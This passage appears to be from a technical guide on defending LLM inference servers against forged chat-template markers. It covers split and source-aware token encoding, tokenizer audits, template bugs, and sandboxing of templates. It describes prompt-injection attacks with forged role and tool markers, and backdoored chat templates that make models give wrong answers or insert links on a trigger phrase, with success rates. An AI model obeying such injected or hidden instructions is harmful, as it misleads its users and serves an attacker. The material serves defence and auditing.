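The remedy for vLLM works because it accepts prompts as token ids. Zhan and colleagues supplied their test prompts that way.

### Rejecting, deleting or splitting

Rejecting any text that contains a marker is easy to implement and check, but it also blocks people who write about chat formats. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the coding-tools company Sourcegraph, krzysztop described working on a repository for learning about language models. The assistant rejected the repository's files as context because they contained markers. A reply explained that this was a deliberate guard against prompt injection and that users couldn't turn it off.

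Rejection can also let an outsider stop an agent by putting a marker in a web page that the agent reads. The request that includes the page fails. Because the application resends the whole conversation on each turn, later requests also fail until the page is removed from the conversation. Rejection works better for short fields where a marker is never legitimate, such as an order number, than for documents.

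Deleting the markers lets the conversation continue. ChatGPT may have done this in 2024, when Karpathy found that it couldn't repeat the end-of-text marker back to him, though he couldn't tell what happened inside the service. But deletion means the model answers a different text from the one the user sent. If a user asks what a marker does, for example, the model receives the question without the marker. Deletion can also join the characters on either side into a new marker, so a filter has to repeat the search until it finds none.

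Another possibility, suggested by one participant in the Sourcegraph discussion, is to replace markers with harmless wording, but every application would need its own rules. There is no standard way to escape reserved tokens, according to the README of Minja, a small templating engine used in programs such as GPT4All. In *minja.hpp*, ochafik leaves users to clean messages before applying a template and recommends no particular method because each model reacts differently.

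Split encoding keeps every character. With it, the assistant could have read krzysztop's files, and the model could have explained the markers in them. It also adds few tokens. When Zhan and colleagues split the four markers of a forged block, the prompt grew by 7 to 33 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Split encoding is the best of these choices for documents and tool results, though the model may still respond to text that looks like a marker.

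If a server turns on `split_special_tokens` for the whole rendered prompt, the tokenizer splits the template's markers along with the forged ones. If the option is off, the tokenizer turns both into reserved ids. The server therefore has to track where each untrusted span begins and ends, and encode that span separately from the template's text.

It also has to send the resulting ids to the model without turning them back into a string. Split markers and reserved markers decode to the same characters, so a later component that decodes the prompt and encodes it again would undo the protection. A step that shortens long conversations could do this without anyone noticing. Zhan and colleagues write that the defence "belongs at the tokenizer call rather than in the string".

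### Keeping track of who wrote what

Besides placing messages between markers, many chat templates trim spaces, convert tool results to JSON, or join several pieces of text. To encode the untrusted spans separately, a server has to track them through these changes.

llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, has a template engine that can do so. It attaches a flag to each string that came from the user's input and carries the flag along as the template processes the string. The output is a list of pieces, each labelled as template text or user input, instead of one plain string. The server can then look for reserved tokens only in the template's pieces. The calling program has to switch this marking on.

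The documentation lists two side effects. First, a template can no longer build a working marker from input, for example by inserting the request's role name between the marker's brackets, because the engine treats the inserted part as user input. This helps security, since a client that controls the role field can't use it to complete a reserved marker, but it will break some existing templates. Second, if a template puts a space before the message, the tokenizer now encodes that space separately instead of merging it with the first word as it normally would.

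According to the documentation, when a template function joins several strings into one, the result keeps the user-input flag only if every part had it. If a template uses such a function to join its own text to a user's, the result loses the flag, and the server could then search the user's words for markers. Simple concatenation is safe because the engine keeps the pieces separate. An operator should test any template that uses the join function.

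### The source-aware encoder

Zhan and colleagues built an encoder for the span-by-span approach. It requires no training and leaves the model unchanged, but the server must already have a record of which spans are untrusted.

Some tokenizers first find added tokens, such as message markers, and set them aside. A normalizer then makes different Unicode spellings of the same text uniform. Next, a pre-tokenizer splits the text into rough pieces, typically words and punctuation, and represents them as bytes. Finally, byte pair encoding merges the bytes in each piece into vocabulary tokens.

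The source-aware encoder keeps two copies of this tokenizer. The normal copy encodes the template's text. The other encodes untrusted spans and skips only the search for added tokens, so a marker in a web page goes through the remaining steps like any other text. Unlike deleting the marker, this lets the decoder recover the original bytes from the ids. On every model configuration the team served, the encoder passed that check and emitted no reserved ids from untrusted text.

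Two simpler versions look correct but fail without raising an error. The first relies on `split_special_tokens`, which splits only the tokens that the configuration declares special. The tokenizer still encodes other reserved tokens whole, including the markers around tool results on Qwen3-8B.

The second is to skip the search by calling the byte-pair step directly. This also skips the normalizer and the pre-tokenizer, so it drops leading spaces, loses accents stored as separate characters, and returns nothing for an emoji. A developer would probably test it on marker strings, which are plain ASCII and come out correctly, so the damage would appear only when users write in French or send an emoji.

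Removing the search for reserved tokens keeps them out of encoded text only if their ids lie outside the base vocabulary, because the merging step can produce any token inside it. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 has five tool-protocol ids inside its base vocabulary, so merging could still assemble a reserved token from a web page's characters.

For this case, the team wrote a constrained encoder. It numbers the byte boundaries of an *n*-byte text from 0 to *n*. Each vocabulary token whose bytes match the text from position *i* to position *j* allows a step from *i* to *j*. The encoder deletes every step that uses a reserved id, then takes the shortest remaining route from 0 to *n*. A route always exists because the vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes. On Kimi-K2, the encoder excluded all five ids and reproduced the text exactly.

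The shortest route is not always the one byte pair encoding produces, so this method could encode some harmless text in a way that was rare in the model's training data. A server can limit that risk by encoding normally first and using the constrained method only for spans where a reserved id appears.

The standard encoder caused no such disturbance on realistic data. Zhan and colleagues ran it on 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo with the injections switched off, and on 17 tool responses from InjecAgent, using the tokenizers of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5. It did not change any tokens. Only text that quotes markers, such as a guide to chat templates, is tokenized differently.

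Encoding the parts separately slightly changes the tokens where the parts meet, because the tokenizer can no longer merge characters across the boundary. In 120 test cases each for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, prompts without split markers grew by at most one token. On 57 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, agents succeeded 69.0% of the time with the defence and 64.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment would probably have missed a loss of a few percentage points, since it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points.

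### Prompts that applications assemble as strings

Some applications mix trusted and untrusted text before the chat template runs. A developer writes a prompt with slots, and a templating engine fills them with a document or a support ticket. Handlebars is one such engine, and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel uses it as its default prompt format. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines whether Handlebars' built-in protection works for prompts.

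Handlebars inserts a value unchanged if the developer puts three braces around the slot's name. With two braces, the documented default, it applies HTML escaping, which replaces characters that have a meaning in web pages (angle brackets, ampersands, quotation marks and equals signs) with harmless codes. It leaves square brackets, colons and the hash signs of Markdown headings unchanged.

Rashidi first checked, without using a model, which role markers survive escaping unchanged:

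| Style of marker | Kinds of marker that survive |
|---|---:|
| ChatML | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 |
| XML-style role tags | 0 of 4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 |
| "Human" and "Assistant" with a colon | 2 of 2 |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 |

In Mustache-style templates, two braces HTML-escape the inserted text, while three insert it unchanged. Escaping alters Llama 2's system tags, which contain angle brackets, but not its instruction tags, which have only square ones. If an attack uses only colon labels and headings, two braces and three produce the same text.

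The study then ran 5,760 trials with four models, all small or now old, in 16 scenarios. The injected text told the model either to drop its task and print a code word, or to reveal a secret. On GPT-4o mini, escaping lowered the success rate of the code-word attack from 68% to 54%. The drop came from attacks using markers that escaping alters. Their success rate fell from 56% to 12% with Llama 3 markers and from 33% to zero with Llama 2 markers. It stayed at 100% for attacks with colon labels and at 88% for those with headings. Each figure for a single marker style comes from 48 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

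Escaping made less difference on the other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini printed the code word in almost every trial even when the injected instruction had no markers, so escaping the markers could prevent little. They revealed the secret less often, in about a third of trials with raw slots and 29% with escaped ones, and neither model's drop was statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injected instruction to print the code word or reveal the secret, with or without escaping.

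Rashidi sent each filled prompt to a hosted service as one user message, and the markers reached the models as ordinary text. On a server that turns marker strings into reserved ids, a marker that survives escaping would be encoded as a reserved token. Rashidi expects the gap between raw and escaped slots to be larger on such a server. Mistral's models are an obvious case because their instruction tokens are written as tags in square brackets.

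Rashidi calls the escaping "free and harmless" and advises developers to keep it while adding a real separation of instructions from data. This advice is reasonable for ordinary prose, but if the slot holds source code, the model receives escape sequences in place of every angle bracket and quotation mark, which makes the code harder to read and quote accurately.

Source-aware encoding can't fully repair a prompt in which the application has already combined its instructions and an untrusted document into one user message. If the server treats the whole message as untrusted, no marker in it can become a reserved id. This protects the real message boundaries, but it also turns any role markers the developer wrote into ordinary text, and the server still can't separate the developer's instructions from the document. The application should send the two as separate messages, with roles that the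 model supports.

### An acceptance test for the server

The test has to examine the ids that enter the model, not just the text. Zhan and colleagues ran automatic checks on every prompt in their experiments, and most of the following steps adapt them for a server:

1. List the written form of every added token in the tokenizer, including those that the configuration doesn't declare special, and any reserved token in the base vocabulary.
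2. Encode each string with the default settings and confirm that it becomes one reserved id. A string that was never reserved would pass the remaining steps without testing anything.
3. Send each string through every field that an outsider can influence, including user text, tool results, file names and any role name the server accepts from the client. The ids for that field must contain no reserved id.
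4. Repeat the request with a harmless word in place of the marker. The ids outside the untrusted span must be identical in both requests.
5. Decode the prompt and compare it with the intended text byte for byte. Include leading spaces, accents stored as separate characters, emoji and several scripts.
6. Encode a sample of normal traffic with the old and the new encoder. Where the text contains no marker, the ids must match, apart from a possible extra token at the edge of a span.
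7. Run the test again after any change to the server program, the tokenizer or the chat template, and run it separately for each model.

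## Auditing the tokenizer for uncovered markers and other faults

A server with split encoding turned on can still encode text from a web page as reserved ids, because the usual option, `split_special_tokens`, covers only some of the tokens that structure a conversation. A setting in the tokenizer's configuration determines which tokens it covers, and that setting also serves another purpose.

### Two kinds of added token

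Each token that developers add to a finished vocabulary has a flag called `special`, which Hugging Face's *Added Tokens* defines as whether to skip the token when decoding. If the flag is true, a program can leave the token out of the text it shows a user; otherwise the token stays in. Whatever the flag's value, the tokenizer by default replaces the token's written form with a single id.

This gives developers a plausible reason to set the flag to false for tool markers, since a program that extracts tool calls from a model's reply needs the markers to find them. But `split_special_tokens` uses the same flag during encoding and splits only tokens whose flag is true, so setting it to false leaves the tool markers unprotected in the prompt.

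In *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a developer listed the 26 added tokens of a Qwen tokenizer. Fourteen have the flag set to true: the end-of-document token, the two message markers and eleven tokens for images and video. The other twelve are the opening and closing markers for tool calls, tool responses and reasoning, plus six tokens for code. With this tokenizer, the option stops text in a web page from opening a new message, but the text can still close the tool response that contains it.

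The developer had started from the library's `all_special_tokens` list, which has only 13 entries because it comes from a different configuration file. An audit based on that list would miss half of the added tokens, including every tool marker.

### The census of 400 chat models

Zhan and colleagues measured how common this gap is. They took the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. They did not filter by developer, size or licence. Many models share a tokenizer set-up, so they grouped those whose tokenizers behaved identically, which left 67 distinct configurations.

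For each model, they encoded the written form of every added token with the option off and on. If the string became the same single id both times, the option did not cover that token. They then sorted the uncovered tokens by function, because the spelling of the same marker varies between model families. The tool-protocol group includes markers for tool calls, tool responses and reasoning.

The team counted an uncovered token only if outside text could produce it. They placed the token's string in a message, rendered the prompt, and checked that the token's id appeared only when the string was there, testing user, system and assistant turns. The count is a lower bound because this rule excludes any token that the template writes anyway, even though an extra copy inside a tool result would still add a false boundary.

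The option left at least one reachable tool-protocol token uncovered in 33 of the 67 configurations, which are used by 255 of the 400 models (64%). Each had between 1 and 19 such tokens, with a median of 4. In four models, the option also missed a reachable role marker, so it failed even to separate messages.

The table gives the counts for the families in the study and their close relatives.

| Models | Added tokens left whole | Of these, tool-protocol tokens |
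|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 | 14 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 (seven models) | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 |

The two Kimi-K2 models have different counts, so an audit of one model in a family may not hold for the next. The zeros for Llama and gpt-oss mean that the option covers all their added tokens, but a server still has to turn it on.

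### What an uncovered tool marker is worth to an attacker

Zhan and colleagues also built a forged block entirely from uncovered tool-protocol tokens, which closes the current tool response and opens a false second one. They compared it with a forged system turn on InjecAgent cases in which the injected instruction is to call a harmful tool. The table shows the identity gap for each attack in percentage points. The gap is the success rate when the forged markers keep their reserved ids minus the rate when the server splits them, at equal token count.

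| Model | Identity gap, forged system turn | Identity gap, forged tool block | How much less often the tool block succeeded than the system turn, reserved ids kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4 | 11.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.7 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 60.2 | 15.7 | 50.7 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 58.8 | 9.4 | 45.2 |

The forged tool block was the weaker attack on every model. That makes sense, because a model has less reason to obey a second tool result than a system message. On GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the option therefore blocks the more dangerous forgery but misses a much weaker one.

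Qwen3 models lose less protection from the option's main target and more from what it misses. Their identity gap was slightly larger for the tool block than for the system turn, and the tool block lost less of its strength. One possible reason is that Qwen3 puts tool results inside user messages, so the text after a forged closing marker is formally part of the user's turn, but the experiment did not test this.

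### An audit procedure

The acceptance test in the previous section shows whether a server lets reserved ids through. To find which tokens are responsible, an operator can repeat the census for a single model. This requires the tokenizer, the chat template and whatever protection the server uses, but not the model itself.

1. Take the acceptance test's list of tokens (the added ones are in `tokenizer.json`) and write down what each one does.
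2. Turn the protection on and encode each token's written form. Flag every string that stays a single id.
3. Put each flagged string inside a system, user, assistant and tool message in turn. Render and encode the conversation as the server would, and count how often the id occurs. If the count is higher than with a harmless word in the same place, anyone who can write text in that role can produce the token.
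4. Fix the tokens that mark messages and roles first, then those for tool results, tool calls and reasoning, and then the rest.

Step 3 counts ids because the template itself adds markers around each tool result. Checking only whether the id is present would give the same result with and without the forged marker.

The source-aware encoder from the previous section covers added tokens regardless of their flag. A smaller fix is to set the flag to true for the uncovered tokens, but only in a separate copy of the tokenizer used to encode untrusted text. If the server also decodes replies with that copy, it may strip the tool markers before they reach the parser. Changing the flag can't protect tokens like Kimi-K2's five, which ordinary merging can produce.

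Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 doesn't turn the conversation into a string before tokenizing it. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a Python program builds the token sequence directly, and vLLM's version of that program treats text from users and tools as ordinary content. The audit is still worth running on K3 because it checks the tokens actually produced.

### Misplaced spaces and doubled beginning tokens

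Inspecting the token ids also reveals faults that involve no attacker. For example, SentencePiece adds single spaces, and their positions change whenever the software splits a conversation differently. These spaces are among the hardest faults to see in a text log.

In version 1 of Mistral's tokenizer, the added space came before the opening instruction tag. Once version 2 had made the tags reserved ids, the space moved to just before the user's first word. The templates that Mistral documents put spaces in these places:

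| Position | V1 | V2 and V3 | V3 with Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first opening instruction marker | Space | None | None |
| Between that marker and the user's text | Space | Space | None |
| Between the user's text and the closing marker | Space | None | None |
| Before the model's reply | Space | Space | None |

Version 3 appears in two columns, so the version number alone doesn't tell a developer which template to use.

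A word usually becomes a different token when a space precedes it, so a misplaced space changes the first token id of a message even though the text looks almost the same. With the SentencePiece versions, the model begins every reply with a space, which some inference programs strip and others keep. The template adds a space when the reply goes back into the conversation, so a program that kept the original space sends two. Mistral calls the spacing extremely important but gives no accuracy figures. A stray space can make answers worse, but it doesn't let an outsider forge a reserved marker.

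Many models also expect a reserved beginning token at the start of the sequence. Mistral's templates include this token. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows that the tokenizer's encoding call defaults to `add_special_tokens=True`, which adds a beginning token on models configured to use one. If a developer renders the template to a string and then encodes it with this default, the sequence can start with two beginning tokens.

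A duplicated beginning token appears as the same id twice at the start of the prompt. Passing `add_special_tokens=False` prevents this when the template has already written the token. If the template hasn't, the same setting leaves the prompt with no beginning token, so checking the first few ids is safer than applying one rule to every model. The Qwen tokenizer in the forum thread has no beginning token, so its prompts don't need one.

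### When the server and the template disagree

A correct template can still produce a wrong prompt if the server calls it incorrectly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot AI's own Kimi K2 service on a benchmark of 4,000 requests. Moonshot AI's service made 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones, while the same model on vLLM 0.11.0 made 218 valid calls.

Most of the failures occurred because the prompt stopped after the user's message, when it should have ended with the opening of an assistant message. The model then continued the text instead of answering. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template function only the arguments that the function names explicitly. Kimi's function accepted `add_generation_prompt`, the argument that adds this opening, through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it without an error.

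The second fault occurred when an earlier tool call had no accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template, which expected a string, wrote the list's code representation into the prompt. The third fault was in vLLM's parser, which discarded otherwise valid calls if the model wrote their identifiers in a slightly different form. The model sometimes copied that form from conversation histories produced by other systems.

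After Moonshot AI updated the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the article gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls still failed validation. In some of them, the model called a tool that appeared in the history but not in the current request. Moonshot AI's service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. An application should refuse to run a tool it did not offer, whether or not the server has this restriction.

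The author found the missing ending by rendering the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished string to a lower-level interface. Most failures disappeared, which showed that the problem was in how vLLM applied the template rather than in the model. The same comparison is a useful first test when a model performs well on its developer's service but badly elsewhere.

### When the template and its specification disagree

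OpenAI published gpt-oss with a written guide to the Harmony format, a software library that produces it, and a Jinja template for other programs. The three did not always agree. In a discussion on OpenAI's model page for gpt-oss-120b, users compared them and found several differences:

- **Remarks before a tool call.** The guide puts text meant for the user in the "commentary" channel. The template put it in "analysis", which relabelled a visible remark as private reasoning when the conversation went back to the model.
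- **The data-type marker.** The model usually writes a reserved token before the word "json" in a function call. The template wrote only the word. The library did the same unless the developer added the token by hand.
- **The end of earlier replies.** The guide ended them with the token that the model generates when it finishes an answer. The template used the ordinary end-of-message token. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the template was right and the guide was wrong.
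- **The stop setting.** The list of tokens that end generation lacked the one that closes a tool call. The model kept writing after its call and, in one user's words, "kind of goes off the rails".

The stop setting poses the clearest safety risk. If the model keeps writing after a tool call, its text takes the place of the tool's real result. A server should stop generation at the end of every tool call and discard any text the model generates after it.

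A maintainer said the template generally followed the library's output because the specification was still changing during development. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, also compared the template with the library and found many differences. Some of its fixes went into OpenAI's official repository.

The default template for gpt-oss-20b lists "commentary" as a valid channel even when a request has no tools. A proposed change, *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*, addresses this. According to the proposal, listing the channel breaks nearly every task that involves no tool call, and removing it produces large accuracy gains.

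Sometimes a user can see the fault. Willison's *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* describes stray end-of-message markers he saw in Phi-4's replies. Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth traced them to errors in Microsoft's released tokenizer and chat template. A marker in a reply is a good reason to inspect the token ids, even if the answer looks fine.

### What a mismatch costs in accuracy

The size of the loss depends on the model and the task. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested small models on assessing job applicants, with and without each model's chat template. The template raised the share of valid answers from 62% to 78% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 32% to 55% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 29% to 58% for Gemma-2-2B. With the template, Gemma's decisions changed more often when only the presentation of a CV changed (46% of the time,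 up from 36%), while both Llama models' decisions changed less often.

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) argues that OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b with tools are hard to reproduce partly because the usual message interface loses information when it converts a conversation. Mavrin encoded messages directly in Harmony and reconstructed the tools the model had seen in training. These changes together helped reproduce the published scores, so the result doesn't show how much the format contributed.

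Applying the native template can lower a model's benchmark score, as it did for all six models tested in one set-up in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). A better score therefore doesn't prove that a prompt is correct. Comparing the prompt's token ids with those from the developer's reference encoder is more reliable, and benchmarks can then help find faults elsewhere in the server.

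Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces an open-source tool for that second check. It publishes the official service's scores and sampling settings, such as 98.4% on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025, so that operators can run the same tests on their own deployment. A much lower score suggests a fault, but a matching score doesn't rule out uncovered markers, because ordinary benchmark questions don't contain them.

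### Reserved tokens the model never learned

A tokenizer can correctly encode text as a token that the model has learned little about. The model learns a useful embedding for a token only if the token occurs often enough in training. Researchers call tokens that occurred rarely or never under-trained. A well-known early example was " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that was a single token in GPT-3's vocabulary and that the model often failed to repeat. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presented automatic ways to find such tokens.

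Reserved tokens are at particular risk because developers may set them aside before having a use for them. If a team uses a spare token as a new role marker, the server can protect the boundary, but the model hasn't learned to recognize it. The marker may have no effect, or an unpredictable one, until the team has trained the model on enough examples.

The length (norm) of a reserved token's embedding vector gives a first indication of whether the embedding was trained. Zhan and colleagues used it to pick reserved tokens with trained embeddings for one of their experiments. An auditor can compare each reserved token's norm with those of markers known to be in use, then check whether the model responds to any outlier as the template intends.

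A chat template in the download doesn't show that the model has learned to use it. Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without chat training, comes with the same template as Qwen3-8B, yet Zhan and colleagues found that base models don't produce the token that ends a turn, so their replies run on to the length limit. The missing stop setting in gpt-oss has a similar effect, but the generated ids can distinguish the two causes. If the end token is there, the server failed to stop, and if it never appears, the model probably hasn't learned to use it.

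## Securing the template file and the inference server

Even if a server encodes every untrusted span correctly, its security still depends on the chat template. Most open models ship their template as a Jinja program inside the model package, and the server runs that program on every request. The server treats all of the program's output as template text, including any reserved tokens. The program can add a system message or put text before the operator's instructions, so whoever writes the template can instruct the model with the authority of the system role.

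### Who supplies the template

Many people who run models on their own hardware use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, the tokenizer's settings and the chat template into one file. Developers usually release full-precision weights, which other people then quantize (store in fewer bits to save memory) and upload as GGUF files. Users therefore often run a template packaged by someone they don't know.

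In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. The files were spread over about 180,000 repositories and contained 3,130 distinct templates. Anyone can replace the template in one of these files and upload the modified file without changing the weights.

### What an altered template can do

Fogel and colleagues built templates with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular condition. The altered templates produced the same prompts as the originals until a chosen phrase appeared in a request, and then added a hidden instruction at the start of the system prompt.

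The team tested 18 models from seven families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, gpt-oss and Aya. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the phrase. When the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, the altered template and the phrase together reduced average accuracy from 90% to 15%. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. When the instruction was to include a certain link, the link appeared in about 90% of answers with both present and in none under the other three conditions.

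Larger models generally followed the instruction more reliably. Llama-3.2-1B still answered 19% of the questions correctly, while Llama-3.1-70B answered only 0.2% correctly. Qwen3-4B was the most resistant, with 68% correct. These numbers mostly measure how well a model follows system instructions. None of the four conditions put the same instruction in an ordinary system prompt, so the experiment can't show whether putting an instruction in the template makes it more effective, though the attack works either way.

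Three of the models gave similar results on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, because all four inference servers run the template before the model receives any input.

Agents were vulnerable too. On AgentDojo, the altered template made gpt-oss-20b carry out the attacker's task in 69% of cases and Mistral-8B in 61%, compared with at most 0.8% without the phrase. Qwen3-8B did so in 19%, and it rarely refused in the other cases. In nearly half of those, its reasoning never took up the hidden instruction, and in another 28% it ran out of tokens while reasoning.

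Defences against prompt injection didn't help much. In AgentDojo, putting delimiters around tool output had no measurable effect because the instruction wasn't in the tool output. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, a warning in the prompt cut Mistral-8B's attack success rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task. Source-aware encoding can't help because it treats the template's text as trusted.

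### What repository scans look for

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. Their published evidence is a screenshot showing that the security scan of one model, a version of Phi-4, finished with no flags.

Hugging Face runs every file through a malware scanner at each commit, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. The *Hub documentation* also lists checks for leaked secrets and unsafe pickles (Python files that can run code when a program loads them), along with scans by the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would also appear on the Hub.

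Where these tools cover templates, they mainly look for code that attacks the computer. The GGUF entries in JFrog's list of model threats and Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* both concern templates that try to execute arbitrary code. A hidden instruction to the model is plain text, so checks for such code would not flag it.

In June 2025 Hugging Face told the researchers that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate change. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. That review is harder than it sounds because a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one, according to *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, a disclosure post from Pillar Security, where Fogel and Cohen work.

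Malicious templates seem to be rare in practice. In *Trust at Inference Time*, James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk examined metadata from about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026. Removing duplicates and noise left roughly 50 templates to inspect, and none was malicious. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates three months later, so Hodgkinson's filtering may have dropped or merged many variants. *Canary*, a small independent audit of more than 130,000 templates, reports 24 dangerous ones, of which 20 try to run code on the server and four manipulate the model's output. The example it quotes comes from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may be an experiment.

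### Rendering templates in a sandbox

An attacker can use a template to attack the server itself if the software runs the template without restrictions. Jinja is a Python library, and an unrestricted template can reach Python functions that open files or start programs. Jinja's sandbox blocks that access.

The Python package llama-cpp-python rendered templates without the sandbox until version 0.2.72. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* rates that flaw 9.6 out of 10. SGLang had the same flaw in a function that ranks documents by relevance. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that a malicious GGUF file could run code on an SGLang server through this function. It recommended `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, a stricter version of Jinja's sandbox, and noted that SGLang's maintainers had not responded. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected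 and rates the flaw 9.8.

Palo Alto Networks offers sample code that renders a GGUF file's template in the sandbox and reports whether rendering raises a security error. The sample supplies no conversation, so it can miss code that runs only when there are messages to format. It therefore does not replace using the sandbox on every request.

Sandboxing doesn't limit how long a template runs, and some servers accept templates from clients. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* describes how a template sent in a request could make vLLM loop until it used up the server's processor time and memory. Red Hat rates this moderate because the attacker needs a login or permission to supply templates. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) describes a related vLLM flaw that let a client block the server for long periods using only the settings it passes to the template. A public service should refuse client templates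 and accept only the few template settings it needs.

None of this affects a hidden instruction, which a fully patched server will still render because the instruction needs only the ordinary text and conditions that every template uses.

### Pinning, comparing and signing

Pinning a template means approving one exact version and refusing to run any other. An operator can record the approved template's hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and have the server check the template file against it at start-up. *Caleta* (2026) points out that this check is only as secure as the way the operator obtained the expected hash. If the hash comes from the same repository as an altered file, the two will match.

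The operator also has to pin everything that can act as a template. A model in Hugging Face's Transformers library can carry several named templates, and when a request includes tools, the library switches to the one called `tool_use` if it exists. The template can also come from the inference server. For Gemma 4 31B, *ASCII Attack* (2026) found that Ollama 0.30.8 supplied the template, while the one stored with the model only passed the prompt through. In that case, the operator has to pin the version of Ollama too.

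A hash can show that a template has changed, but someone has to compare the template with the developer's release to tell whether the change matters. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows the lines that differ. Their own alterations added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long, so they are much easier to spot in a comparison than by reading the whole file.

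They consider this check impractical at scale because many legitimate templates also differ from the original. Organisations add their own system prompts, and developers such as Unsloth fix mistakes. This is a serious problem for a repository with thousands of templates, but a team that deploys five models can read five comparisons and ask for a reason for every difference. The most suspicious changes are sentences addressed to the model and conditions that depend on what a user wrote rather than on who wrote it, though both also occur in harmless templates.

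Fogel and colleagues suggest that repositories automatically scan for such patterns, but concede that an attacker who expects the scan can disguise the patterns. Testing the model's answers is a poor alternative, because the altered template behaves exactly like the original until the trigger phrase appears.

The simplest protection is to ignore the downloaded template. llama.cpp's server, for instance, can load a template from a separate file. The operator can get that file from the model's developer, review it once, keep it with the rest of their code and require a second person to approve changes. The operator should also confirm that the server uses this file for every kind of request, because SGLang's flaw was in a function most users never call.

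Signing can show who published a file. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes OpenSSF Model Signing, a format for signing the hashes of all the files in a model directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

A signature doesn't show that a file's contents are harmless, since someone who alters a template can sign the altered file. The developer's signature on the original weights also doesn't cover a GGUF file that someone else made from them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular GGUF repositories and found that none recorded enough about the build for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly. Even an exact rebuild would not expose a bad template, because the person who quantizes the model usually supplies the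 template too, and the rebuild would copy it. Checking the template doesn't require a rebuild, because it is text and can be compared directly with the developer's version.

### Safety text in the template

Fogel and colleagues also used the template's position for defence, with a safety template that removes role markers from the user's text and labels that text as untrusted. They tested it on one model per family, with and without a safety-oriented system prompt. The tests used 100 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's safety training) and 100 ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts each model refused.

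| Model | Neither | System prompt only | Template only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-8B | 29 | 39 | 29 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 78 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84 | 87 | 93 | 92 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 46 | 47 | 53 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56 | 73 | 70 | 63 |
| Phi 3.1 Mini | 63 | 71 | 73 | 79 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72 | 73 | 84 | 88 |

The study reports an average increase of 12.5% for the combination, meaning percentage points (from about 61% to 73%). The detailed results include one refusal of an ordinary question, by gpt-oss, although the study reports none.

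Combining the template with the system prompt beat the system prompt alone on six of the seven models, but on Llama 3.1 it did worse than either measure by itself. Because the template both filters and labels the user's text, the experiment can't show which of these helped. The experiment also didn't test the same wording in the system prompt and in the template, so the gain may come from more safety text.

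The ordinary questions were factual ones from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and hardly any model would refuse them. They can't show whether the template makes a model refuse legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. None of this protects against an altered template, because whoever replaces the template also removes the safety text.

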